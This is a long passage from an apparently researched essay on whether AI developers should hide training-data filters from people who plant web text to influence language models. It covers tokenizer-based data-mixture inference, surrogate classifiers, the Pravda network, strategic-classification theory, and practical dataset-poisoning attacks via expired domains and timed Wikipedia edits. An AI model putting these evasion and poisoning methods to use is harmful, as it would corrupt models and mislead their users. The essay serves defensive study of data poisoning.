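Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from revealing their training data, and note that Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. They suggest that companies keep their computing power secret because of competition. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that developers became more secretive about data to gain a competitive advantage and to avoid liability. These are outsiders' explanations, and the companies might give different ones.

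Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google have cited security when declining to disclose some items. They mention this while discussing the theft of model weights, which is a different threat from planted web text. Neither group of researchers reports a company saying that it hides its web filters to keep seeders out.

Each reason would justify hiding something different. An author suing over copied books needs to know which books a company used, and knowing a filter's punctuation threshold wouldn't help. A competitor would gain most from the full recipe, including the experiments that failed. A company worried only about seeders would mainly need to withhold whatever lets them calculate a page's score, and could publish much more than most of these companies do.

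### Papers and staff

Companies reveal some of their preferences in technical reports. *Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia's report on a family of language models, describes classifiers that rate documents from 0 to 3 for educational content, sort the highly educational ones by difficulty, and assign each document to a subject. Nvidia found it most helpful to give extra weight to highly educational material at high-school and undergraduate level in important subjects. A seeder could learn from this that textbook-like writing does well, but couldn't use the report to score a draft.

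An employee could reveal much more, including the classifier. If a propagandist obtained a filter this way, neither side would have much reason to announce it, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that leaks are rare. A stolen classifier would become less useful when the company trained a new one.

### Estimating the data mixture

Companies often release a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. Hayase, Liu and colleagues found in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) that a tokenizer also reveals the mixture of languages and sources in the text used to build it.

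Most modern language models use byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens. It starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in the training text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats. The finished tokenizer contains the list of merges in order. In GPT-4o's list, a semicolon followed by a line break comes 52nd. That pair is common in code but rare in prose, so the training text must have included a lot of code.

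Each merge puts a limit on the possible mixtures. Let αᵢ be the share of category i in the training text, and let cᵢ(x) be how often pair x occurs in a sample of that category after all the earlier merges. If the tokenizer merged pair m next, then for every other pair p:

Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢcᵢ(p)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "t" followed by "h" occurs 20,000 times in a sample of English and 4,000 times in an equally large sample of code. The semicolon pair occurs 100 times in the English and 12,000 times in the code. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, the share of code α must satisfy 100(1 − α) + 12,000α ≥ 20,000(1 − α) + 4,000α, so code made up at least 71% of the text. Later merges narrow the range further. Since the samples never match the original text exactly, Hayase and colleagues allow small violations of these inequalities and choose the shares that minimize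 the total violation.

They tested the method on tokenizers trained on known mixtures. Their results imply a typical error of about 0.01 percentage points for mixtures of 112 languages and 1.3 points for mixtures of five kinds of source: web pages, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia. They then estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the text used to train Claude's was code.

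These estimates describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Llama 3's developers copied the first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so those merges reflect another company's data. More importantly for seeders, the method treats web text as one category, so it can estimate the amount of web text but cannot identify which pages a filter rejected or why.

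*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) calls the output of the earlier tokenizer method coarse-grained and aims to estimate how common individual tokens were. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes using distinctive tokens to tell whether a particular dataset was in the training text. This method might in principle show the operators of a very large network of sites that some of their text had survived filtering. But a string becomes a token only if it is frequent in the whole training text, so a few hundred planted comments would be very unlikely to be detectable this way.

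Researchers can also estimate a model's training mixture from its output. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) sampled 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model, using only a start-of-text or end-of-text marker as the prompt. The share of web-like text in the samples closely tracked its share in the training data (a correlation of 0.916), but finer features of style matched the training data less closely. Heuristic rules mostly measure such features, so this method probably reveals little about the rules.

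*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also classifies a model's output, then corrects for the classifier's tendency to confuse similar categories. The estimated training mixture overlapped with the true one by 79% to 95% with six broad categories, 62% to 66% with 17, and only 30% with 87 programming languages. All the test models had documented training data, so these figures may not carry over to commercial chatbots, whose later training also changes how they write. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests that such methods could reveal the "rough profile" of closed models. A seeder would need much more detail to tell whether a particular page will pass the filter.

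### Public classifiers as surrogate filters

A seeder facing a closed pipeline has no examples of accepted and rejected pages with which to train an imitation of the filter. The seeder can instead use a public classifier as a substitute. This works well if the company uses the same classifier, and less well if its hidden classifier only selects similar pages.

Developers of published datasets reuse one another's filters. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues combined DCLM's classifier with two of their own. They trained those two by FineWeb-Edu's method, on the same 460,000 pages but with ratings from other language models. They left out FineWeb-Edu's classifier because it had learned from Llama 3's ratings, which raised a licensing problem. *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024), which describes a Chinese dataset, compared the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM methods and chose the former. *GneissWeb* (2025) starts from FineWeb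 and adds new classifiers, so every page in it has also passed FineWeb's rules.

These examples make it plausible that companies also reuse public classifiers in private, since it saves work. They don't prove it, because all three teams described their methods openly. The licensing problem also suggests that some companies would rather train a new classifier than use a free one.

If a company has its own classifier, a surrogate is useful only to the extent that the two agree. Su and colleagues measured agreement between the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on a 2021 crawl. At least one classifier rated 11.36 million documents as high quality, but both chose only 1.15 million of them, or 10.1%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone chose 35.4%, and DCLM's alone chose 54.4%.

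The more useful figure for a seeder is how often a page accepted by one classifier also passes the other. DCLM's classifier accepted 22% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's accepted (1.15 of 5.18 million), and FineWeb-Edu's accepted 16% of the pages that DCLM's accepted. In a related test on 13 crawls, DCLM's classifier rated 11% of the text as high quality. An open filter that agrees this little with a hidden one is a poor surrogate, because passing FineWeb-Edu's classifier roughly doubled a page's chance of passing DCLM's but still left the page more likely to fail.

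But those figures come from ordinary pages. A seeder could write a page that scores well on both public classifiers, and such a page might do better than average on a third, though nobody has measured by how much. It could also fail on the third. In the page-format experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the format that did best under FineWeb failed completely under DCLM.

How much a secret filter hides also depends on how the company combines its classifiers. Su and colleagues gave each document the highest of its three scores, so a page in the top 5% on DCLM's public classifier gets the top quality label even if the other two rate it badly. They also exempted high-scoring pages from the heuristic rules. If a closed laboratory used the same design, a seeder who guessed just one of its classifiers could get past all of them. Requiring all three to agree would make the filter much harder to pass,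 but would also discard a lot of good text. Su and colleagues used the highest score because it raised the share of text rated as high quality to 25%, compared with 9% to 14% for the three classifiers separately.

### Waiting for the model

A seeder can score a draft against a published filter, change a paragraph and score it again within seconds. If the pipeline is closed, the seeder has to post the page, then wait for a crawler to fetch it and for the company to build a dataset and train and release a model. This can take many months, and the company may have changed its filters by then.

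The result is also hard to interpret. Suppose a firm posts 50 pages recommending its useless blight spray, and the next version of a chatbot doesn't recommend it. The crawler may have missed the pages, the filter may have rejected them, or deduplication may have removed them. The model may also have trained on all 50 without any lasting effect, as happened with plain-text statements in the largest model that Graf and colleagues tested. Rewriting the pages to suit the filter would help only if the filter had rejected them. If the chatbot does recommend the spray, it may have learned about it from an old forum post, or found one of the pages through a web search while answering.

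A careful seeder could post many versions at once, each with a different unusual phrase, and later check which phrases the model can complete. Waight and colleagues used a similar test to look for Chinese state text in commercial models. But models complete a phrase most reliably when they have seen it many times, which a single page can't ensure. Statistical tests can also look for signs that a model trained on a particular document, but Luo and colleagues point out that these often need the model's internal probabilities or a carefully matched set of other documents, and can fail when conditions change.

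This delay mainly hurts seeders who need to revise their pages to get them through, such as a firm with a bare product page.

### The Pravda network

If the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin sites is aimed at chatbots, as DFRLab believes, secret filters haven't deterred its operators, who evidently think the effort is worthwhile even though they can't test their articles against the leading companies' training filters.

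It is not known whether the articles get through those filters. The measurements of the network's influence in 2026 mostly concern live search, in which a chatbot looks up web pages while answering a question. A search system, not the curation pipeline, chooses those pages, and an article can appear in an answer soon after publication. A chatbot can therefore cite a Pravda site without having trained on it.

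To measure the effect on training, researchers would at least have to switch off search. Even then, a model that repeated one of the network's claims might have learned it from the source the network copied.

Live search also gives the operators a reason to keep publishing even if training filters reject every article. They can ask a chatbot a question and see within minutes whether it cites their pages. If it does, the network is reaching readers. The pages also stay online, where crawlers can collect them for future models at no extra cost to the network.

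### What outsiders can't check

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out whether a filter works. *propella-1* (2026) presents a model that labels documents by several properties, and applies it to 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers in Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. Higher tiers had better content on average, but even the top one included heavy marketing, thin content and incomplete documents. The model's labels may contain errors, but anyone can check them against the documents, which are public. Outsiders cannot check whether a commercial laboratory's best tier contains more or less marketing than Nvidia's.

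A company's own test results are a poor substitute for this kind of check. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier that asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a judgement had the best F1 score, so an outsider who saw only the scores would have picked it. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second step after their chosen classifier, the filtered model did slightly better than the unfiltered one on the test of hazardous knowledge, although the filter was meant to lower that result. They suspect that the documents Claude had written for testing the classifiers differed too much from real training data. They discovered the problem only because they could filter the real data and train models on the result.

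## Formal models of hidden and published classifiers

No one has directly measured what hiding a given filter changes, but computer scientists have studied the question in theory, in a field called strategic classification. In its models, a decision-maker picks a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who can spend effort or money to change what the rule measures. Publishing the rule is better in some models and hiding it is better in others, depending largely on whether the people who deserve to be accepted also adapt to the rule.

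### A game between a judge and the judged

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with an example from school admissions. Students from homes with many books tend to do well, so a school might use the number of books in an applicant's home to decide whom to admit. Once parents find out, they can buy books that nobody reads, and the number of books no longer predicts how well a student will do.

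The model turns this into a game between two players, called Jury and Contestant. For a text filter, x is a page as its author first wrote it, and D describes how common each kind of page is. The correct decision on the page is h(x), which is +1 for accept and −1 for reject. Changing page x into page y costs c(x, y). Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f. Contestant, knowing f, replaces each page x with a version Δ(x). The payoffs are:

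Jury: Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

Contestant: E[f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))]

The changes are assumed not to improve the page, so Jury wants to judge the original version correctly. Acceptance raises Contestant's payoff from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so Contestant alters a rejected page whenever an acceptable version would take less than 2 units of effort. Jury can anticipate this by raising the cutoff by as much as Contestant could raise a page's score with that effort. Bad pages then fall short, but Contestant must also alter good pages near the old cutoff to get them accepted.

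Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal f when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each version of a page has a number and a change costs the author the amount by which that number rises. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that this makes the change between any two versions free in at least one direction. That is reasonable for a single quality score, which anyone can lower at no cost, but less so for whole pages, because adding full stops and changing the vocabulary each take separate work.

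*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* notes that Brückner and Scheffer had spam filtering in mind when they published an earlier version of the model in 2011. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the assumptions about how hard it was for them to adapt were partly wrong.

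They considered secrecy unreliable and wanted published classifiers to perform about as well as secret ones, but they accepted that the analysis might show secrecy to be necessary in some cases.

### A quality score from 0 to 5

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 pages have whole-number scores from 0 to 5, the scale FineWeb-Edu's classifier uses. Seeders wrote 30 of them, all scoring 2. Honest authors wrote the other 70, of which 40 score 3 and 30 score 4. The developer wants to keep all the honest pages and reject all the seeders' pages. If nobody altered their pages, a cutoff of 3 would do both.

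Now suppose that any author can raise a page by at most one point, at a cost of 1.5. If the developer publishes a cutoff of 3, the seeders raise all 30 of their pages and get them in, because admission is worth 2 per page. If the developer publishes a cutoff of 4 instead, the seeders can't reach it, but the 40 honest pages that score 3 also fail unless their authors know about the filter and raise them to 4.

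The developer could also toss a coin to choose a cutoff of 3 or 4 and keep the result secret. A seeder who raises a page to 3 then has a 50% chance of success, worth 1 on average. That is less than the cost of 1.5, so the seeders leave their pages alone. The developer makes no mistakes when the cutoff is 3 and loses 40 honest pages when it is 4, an average of 20 mistakes.

| Developer's choice | Mistakes if honest authors never adapt | Mistakes if they all adapt when it pays |
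|---|---|---|
| Publish a cutoff of 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Publish a cutoff of 4 | 40 | 0 |
| Hide it at 3 or 4; raising a page costs 1.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Hide it at 3 or 4; raising a page costs 0.5 | 35 | 15 |

Hiding the cutoff is best when honest authors never adapt and the cost of raising a page's score is high. If all honest authors adapt, publishing a cutoff of 4 is better, because authors who know the cutoff can make sure they pass. When the cost is only 0.5, seeders raise their pages' scores even for a half chance of passing. Hiding the cutoff then gives the average of the results from publishing each of the two cutoffs, so it can't beat the better one. In this example, secrecy helps only if it leads seeders to give up.

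The coin toss is a simple case of a design in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020). The decision-maker publishes a list of possible rules with the odds of each, and people decide what to change before one is drawn. In one example, half the population is qualified, and an unqualified person can pass for qualified by giving up half of what acceptance is worth. Every fixed rule is right 50% of the time. A rule that accepts everyone who appears qualified and a random half of the rest is right 75% of the time, because pretending now gains an unqualified person no more than they give up.

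Braverman and Garg also prove that this advantage disappears unless the decision-maker is committed to the lottery. In the 100-page example, once the seeders have left their pages at 2, the developer would do best to ignore the coin and use 3. Seeders who expected this would raise their pages.

The best odds depend on the seeders' costs. With a cost of exactly 1.5, the developer could use the lower cutoff three times in four without tempting them, and would lose only 10 honest pages on average. If the true cost were slightly lower, all 30 seeders would find it worth trying. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) deals with a decision-maker who doesn't know people's costs and learns by posting one classifier after another and watching the responses. A developer who builds a dataset once or twice a year would get few chances to learn this way.

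### When hiding a rule raises error

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, kept the basic model but hid the classifier. People see some past decisions, use them to form a guess f̂ of the real rule f, and alter their features to satisfy the guess. The decision-maker has designed f for people who know it, and hopes that the guesses will be close enough. Write err(f, f̂) for the share of wrong decisions when people respond to the guess, and err(f, f) for the share when they know the rule. The price of opacity is the difference:

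price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

A positive price means hiding the rule causes extra errors. Suppose the developer in the example hides a cutoff of 4, and all the honest authors are willing to revise their pages to pass but wrongly guess that the cutoff is 3. The 40 whose pages score 3 leave them unchanged and fail. If the developer had published the cutoff, all 40 would have passed, so the price is 0.40 − 0 = 0.40.

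Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding f can change people's results only from acceptance to rejection, because people who know the rule already get in whenever doing so is worth the effort. They call the people whose results change the enlargement set, E. Some of them deserved to get in and others didn't, so the price of opacity equals the share of deserving cases that hiding turns away minus the share of undeserving cases that it keeps out.

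This leads to a sufficient condition for a positive price:

Pr(E) > 2 err(f\*, f\*) + 2ε₁

Here f\* is the best possible published rule, and ε₁ is the extra error of f, the rule in use. The right-hand side is therefore twice the error f would make if published. The undeserving members of E are all people the published rule would wrongly accept, so they can't outnumber that rule's errors. If E is more than twice as large as those errors, most of its members must be deserving, and hiding the rule does more harm than good.

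E can be large even when people's guesses are nearly right. In one test, Ghalme and colleagues drew scores from a standard normal distribution and counted everyone above 0 as deserving to get in. People could raise their scores by up to 2 units, so the cutoff had to be about 2 to admit only the deserving. Around 48% of the population scored between 0 and 2 and had to reach the cutoff to get in. Anyone who guessed that the cutoff was 1.98 stopped there and failed. The price of opacity was about 0.5 when each person saw only a few past decisions, and it levelled off at about 0.3 after roughly 100 decisions, even though the guessed rules were almost correct by then.

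Another experiment used 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few past decisions, and by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. When applicants saw few decisions, the hidden rule rejected about half of the creditworthy applicants who would have been approved under a published rule.

The price of opacity can also be negative, as Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the developer in the example hides a cutoff of 3, the honest authors change nothing, and the seeders wrongly guess that the cutoff is 4. They think they can't reach 4, so they don't try. Publishing the cutoff would have let in their 30 pages, so the price is −0.30.

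### Revealing part of the rule

A decision-maker can also release a true but incomplete description of its classifier. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) assume that people start with beliefs about which classifiers are likely. The decision-maker names a set of classifiers that includes the real one, and people rule out the rest. A lender might say, for example, that it doesn't consider collateral.

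Suppose scores can now take any value, a page deserves to get in if its original score is above 3, and the real cutoff is 3.5. All authors adapt and are willing to raise their pages' scores by up to one point. They initially think the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 3.3 and 4.2.

| What the developer reveals | What authors do | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The cutoff is 3.5 | Pages above 2.5 climb to 3.5 if they are below it | Pages from 2.5 to 3 get in |
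| Nothing | Pages above 3.2 climb to 4.2 to be certain | Pages from 3 to 3.2 fail |
| The cutoff is between 3.4 and 4 | Pages above 3 climb to 4 | None |

These results follow from a formula by Cohen and colleagues for beliefs spread evenly over a range. The vague statement works because its upper end is exactly one point above the level that deserves acceptance. The developer could have done equally well by publishing a cutoff of 4, but in the formula the cutoff is already fixed.

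In another of their examples, keeping the cutoff vague works better than publishing any cutoff. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, only people above 1.9 deserve to get in, and everyone is willing to climb up to 1 unit. The best published cutoff is 2, but it gives the right decision only 55% of the time because everyone above 1 climbs to it. Now suppose the cutoff is still 2, but people think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. If the decision-maker leaves them with this belief, there are no mistakes. Undeserving people who start below 1.8 climb no higher than 1.8, and those between 1.8 and 1.9 stay where they are, so they all fail. People above 1.9 are close enough to 2 that the extra climb is worthwhile, so they pass.

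Finding the best partial release requires knowing what people believe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is computationally intractable for arbitrary beliefs. Developers would struggle to use the method on a web filter because they know little about what seeders believe.

A more general result holds for any beliefs, provided the cutoff is at least as strict as the true standard. Revealing nothing never lets in more undeserving cases than revealing everything, but revealing everything never turns away more deserving cases than revealing less. So a developer worried mainly about planted text would lean towards secrecy, and one worried about losing good pages would lean towards publication, if good authors respond to what they learn.

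### Hiding whether an image model has a defence

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested attacks on image classifiers, a setting in which no honest party adapts. The attacker changes an image enough to make the classifier mislabel it, but too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker without access to the target model has to develop the change on a surrogate model.

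The defender chooses between an ordinary model and one built to resist such attacks, and the attacker makes the same choice for the surrogate. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers generally did better when their choice matched the defender's, but matching helped far more against ordinary models. The table shows how many percentage points higher the target's error rate was, on average, when the surrogate matched.

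| Target model | CIFAR-10 (small images) | ImageNet (larger images) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 49.20 | 25.05 |
| Defended | 4.61 | 1.71 |

These comparisons are cautious. Fenaux and colleagues compared the undefended surrogate with the best of three defended ones for undefended targets, and with the worst of the three for defended targets. Some individual attacks gained much more. For example, the damage the VNI-FGSM attack did to defended CIFAR-10 models rose from 3.4 points with an undefended surrogate to 17.2 with a defended one.

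Fenaux and colleagues compared two games to estimate how much openness hurts the defender. In the first, the defender keeps its choice secret, so both sides in effect move at the same time. In the second, the defender moves first and the attacker sees the choice. The results for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet show how the games differ. The numbers are the target's error rates, which the attacker wants to be high.

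| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who moves first expects the attacker to choose a surrogate that matches the defender's model. The error rate would then be 58.16% without the defence and 36.41% with it, so the defender uses the defence. A defender who moves in secret can do slightly better by using an undefended model 21.53% of the time. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses (for the undefended one, 0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01). Moving openly therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

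Openness hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, but not in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the defender's loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Matching can gain an attacker 49 points but still make little difference to the game, because a sensible defender rarely leaves the model undefended.

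Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security. Their games could not have shown that it helps, because one side's gain is the other's loss and an attacker who sees the defender's choice can't do worse. They also didn't let the open defender publish odds. By a standard theorem about such games, a defender who announced a 21.53% chance of using an undefended model, but hid the outcome of each draw, would do as well as one who said nothing, so the loss comes from revealing the outcome.

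### Applying the models to web text

None of these studies tested training filters, so applying their results to web text is inference. The loan applicants in the work of Ghalme and colleagues have good reason to learn the lender's rule because they want a loan. Most web authors probably neither know nor care whether a training filter accepts their pages. A gardener writing about tomato blight, for example, is unlikely to rewrite her article to suit a classifier. Marketers are an exception, as Common Crawl's guide for search-engine specialists shows.

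If only seeders adapt, every page in the enlargement set belongs to a seeder. If the developer is also right to want those pages out, hiding a given filter can't cause it to lose any good pages, and the price of opacity is zero or negative. The case for publishing based on Ghalme and colleagues' model therefore doesn't apply to filters that honest authors ignore.

Some honest authors might adapt, though. In the 100-page example with a cost of 1.5, the hidden cutoff leads to 20 mistakes on average. Publishing a cutoff of 4 would exclude 40 honest pages if nobody adapted, so it does better only if authors raise the scores of more than half of those pages. The authors who adapt would probably be organisations with staff to do the work. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) finds more generally that the burden of adapting can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that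 the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

The theory also has trouble with populations in which some people adapt and others don't. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt argue that combining standard classification with the assumption that people are perfectly rational gives brittle results. This combination predicts abrupt jumps in how a whole population responds to a rule, but researchers often don't observe such jumps. The exact break-even point of one half shouldn't be taken as an estimate for the web.

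The assumptions about seeders matter just as much. Secrecy can keep out only pages that would fail as first written but that their authors could revise to pass if they knew the rule. In the example, if the seeders' pages had scored 3 from the start, a cutoff of 3 would have let them in whether or not the developer published it. The model fits the firm with a bare product page better than it fits fluent propagandists or people who plant comments.

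A seeder who can have a language model rewrite pages for almost nothing will try even when the chance of success is low, as in the last row of the 100-page table. Such a seeder can also allow for a bad guess by aiming well above the suspected cutoff. Many of the applicants in Ghalme and colleagues' tests failed because they stopped just short of the cutoff, a mistake that cheap rewriting would make easy to avoid.

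The image study fits the web better because it has no honest party who adapts, but its defender hides only one yes-or-no fact. Publishing a classifier's weights and cutoff reveals much more, so the resulting loss could be well over 1.04 points. Fenaux and colleagues' attackers had surrogates built for the same task as the target, and usually from the same data. A public text classifier may be a much poorer surrogate for a hidden one.

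In all these models, a rule's quality depends on its decisions and, in some cases, on the effort people spend satisfying it. The models leave out the benefit of outsiders finding faults in a published filter, as they did with C4's blocklist. If seeing the filter would let only a few more seeders pass it, even a small benefit from outside checks could outweigh the benefit of secrecy.

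## Publishing the method and keeping a part secret

A developer could publish most of a pipeline and hide one small part, much as a cipher can have a public algorithm and a secret key. The clearest example concerns how datasets collect their content, before any filter runs. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that an attacker could know in advance what several popular datasets would collect, and in one case also when they would collect it. One of their remedies keeps the method public and hides only a random value. A text filter is harder to protect this way because the finished dataset can reveal what the developer tried to hide.

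### Two attacks on predictable collection

In the first attack, someone buys an expired domain that appears in a published list of image addresses and serves different pictures to anyone who downloads the dataset later. This attack led LAION to compute fingerprints of its images.

Carlini and colleagues estimated the cost of this attack for ten datasets. At July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in any one of them. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, from 2021, or at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a 2014 dataset of faces. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and $1,000 would have bought control of about 0.1% of it on the day it was released.

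To find out whether anyone would receive altered pictures, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and answered every request with an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have tampered with. They also replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model give a chosen picture the wrong label 60% of the time. The team found no sign of a real attack in the two datasets they checked.

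The second attack concerns Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots that developers use for training. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied. The copying program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia, which runs the site, published the starting time. From 18 months of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits, and they expect that account blocks and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

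### Three remedies, one of which needs a secret

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the Wikipedia weakness before the paper came out. Carlini's team recommended cryptographic hashes for the image lists. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, so a download program can discard any picture whose hash doesn't match the original. The team also suggested two changes to the timing for Wikipedia.

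| Remedy | Secret it needs | Estimated protection | Adoption the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| List a hash for every image | None | Complete, if the download program checks the hashes | Six datasets |
| Copy Wikipedia articles in random order over 24 hours | The order | About 90% of articles | None |
| Hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections | None | Catches 90% of vandalism, up from 50% with a five-minute wait | None |

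Four of the six datasets are LAION collections, and the other two are called Conceptual Captions. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that sent about three-quarters of the download requests they received.

Checking hashes also rejects pictures with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the smaller Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A hash check would have discarded 62% of the available pictures, many of which the sites had probably just resized or saved in another format.

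The 90% figure for random order comes from the time editors take to catch vandalism, about 2.5 hours on average. If the program could reach an article at any point in 24 hours, it would find a single bad edit still in place only about a tenth of the time (2.5 ÷ 24). An attacker with many accounts could weaken this protection by repeatedly restoring the edit.

The random order works much like a cryptographic key. Wikimedia could announce that it shuffles the articles without helping anyone who didn't know the particular order. It could also draw a new order for every snapshot, because the order of copying doesn't affect the quality of the articles.

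Outsiders could probably work out an old key, but it would be harmless. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, but not the time at which it copies each article. The last edit in a snapshot and the first one missing from it show roughly when the program copied the article. By combining this evidence across articles, Carlini and colleagues estimated the copying times to within 27 minutes on average. These times help predict the next snapshot if the order is fixed, but they wouldn't help if each snapshot used a new random order.

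### Choosing a filter at random

A filter's settings do affect quality, so a developer can't change them as freely. The key would have to select among settings that find useful text about equally well but treat a seeder's page differently.

Small changes to a cutoff meet the first condition but mostly fail the second. FineWeb removes pages on which at least 67% of lines are short, and its developers found that 69% worked almost as well. If they had secretly chosen a random cutoff between 63% and 71%, the blight article in the earlier example, with 60% short lines, would have passed at any value in that range. A seeder whose page failed could revise it so that less than 63% of its lines were short.

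Choosing between whole classifiers makes a bigger difference. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, DCLM's classifier accepted only 22% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's accepted. Suppose a developer secretly picks one of the two at random, with equal odds, and a seeder has written pages that pass FineWeb-Edu's. If DCLM's classifier would accept 22% of those pages too, 61% would pass on average (½ × 100% + ½ × 22%), and 39% would be blocked. If the seeder managed to satisfy both classifiers, all the pages would pass.

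Each classifier finds pages that the other misses, so using one at random would collect on average only 55% of the pages that at least one of them rated as high quality. That is a large loss for a developer who would otherwise have combined them, as Su and colleagues did, but a much smaller one for a developer who planned to use a single classifier anyway.

The effect of the coin toss also depends on whether the developer tosses once for the whole dataset or once for each page. Suppose a seeder has 400 pages that pass one classifier and fail the other, and wants 250 in the dataset, the number that worked in the backdoor experiment by Souly and colleagues. With one toss for the whole dataset, there is a 50% chance that all 400 get in. With a separate toss for each page, about 200 get in, and the chance of reaching 250 is less than one in a million. But a seeder who knows about the coin can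 post 600 such pages and will then almost always reach 250. Tossing for each page therefore forces the seeder to post more pages, which is a small obstacle for someone who can generate them automatically. A firm with a single product page that passes only one classifier has a 50% chance of getting it in either way.

### Keyed detectors for network attacks

Security researchers have been adding secret keys to classifiers for about twenty years to protect the programs that scan network traffic for attacks. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) applied Kerckhoffs's principle by giving each installation its own key. The key makes each installation behave differently enough from the others that attackers gain little from knowing the detection method. In *KIDS*, Mrdovic and Drazenovic (2010) proposed another keyed detector for the same purpose.

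An earlier design shows how such a key can work. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo (2006), in *Anagram*, built a detector that records the short runs of bytes found in a site's normal traffic. It then examines each new packet, the small unit in which data crosses a network, and computes:

score = number of runs never seen before ÷ total number of runs

With runs of five bytes, the detector caught every attack in the test while wrongly flagging about 0.006% of normal packets.

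An attacker can lower a packet's score by padding the attack with normal data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of a packet's 1,000 runs are unfamiliar, giving it a score of 0.06. To counter padding, the detector can secretly divide each packet into two parts, score them separately and keep the higher score. If one part has 400 runs and 50 of them are unfamiliar, the score rises to 0.125. An attacker who doesn't know where the divisions are can't tell where padding would lower the score.

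In tests by Wang and colleagues, the divided version's false alarm rate was similar on average but varied more from one secret division to another. The detector would have to flag 10% to 25% of all packets to catch an attacker who spread the attack over many heavily padded packets. Wang and colleagues considered this acceptable because their design sends flagged packets to a slower, closely monitored server instead of blocking them. A curation pipeline could similarly pass suspicious pages to a more compute-intensive language model for a second check.

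*Randomized anagram revisited* (2014) reports that an attacker who could send test inputs for a short time could recover the secret division, and that evasion was then easier than if the detector had used no division. A leaked secret can therefore make a system less secure than having no secret, although the paper also describes a simple countermeasure.

Applying this to text is an inference. Scoring random parts of a page separately would make it harder to hide a bare product list among paragraphs of good prose. It could also expose a badly written comment under a good article, which scoring the whole page tends to miss. But Wang and colleagues note that an attacker can succeed by making the data look normal in every randomly chosen part. At least 15% to 20% of the runs in their padded test packets still looked unfamiliar, so this is difficult to do with attack code. A propagandist can do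 it easily, because false sentences can be as fluent as true ones in every paragraph.

### How released data gives the secret away

An attacker testing a network detector may get an answer within minutes, whereas a seeder testing a closed pipeline may wait months. Publishing the dataset removes much of the protection this delay provides. If the raw crawl is public too, anyone can compare the two and see which pages the pipeline removed. Running the published steps on the raw crawl accounts for most of those removals, and the hidden rule must have removed the remaining pages.

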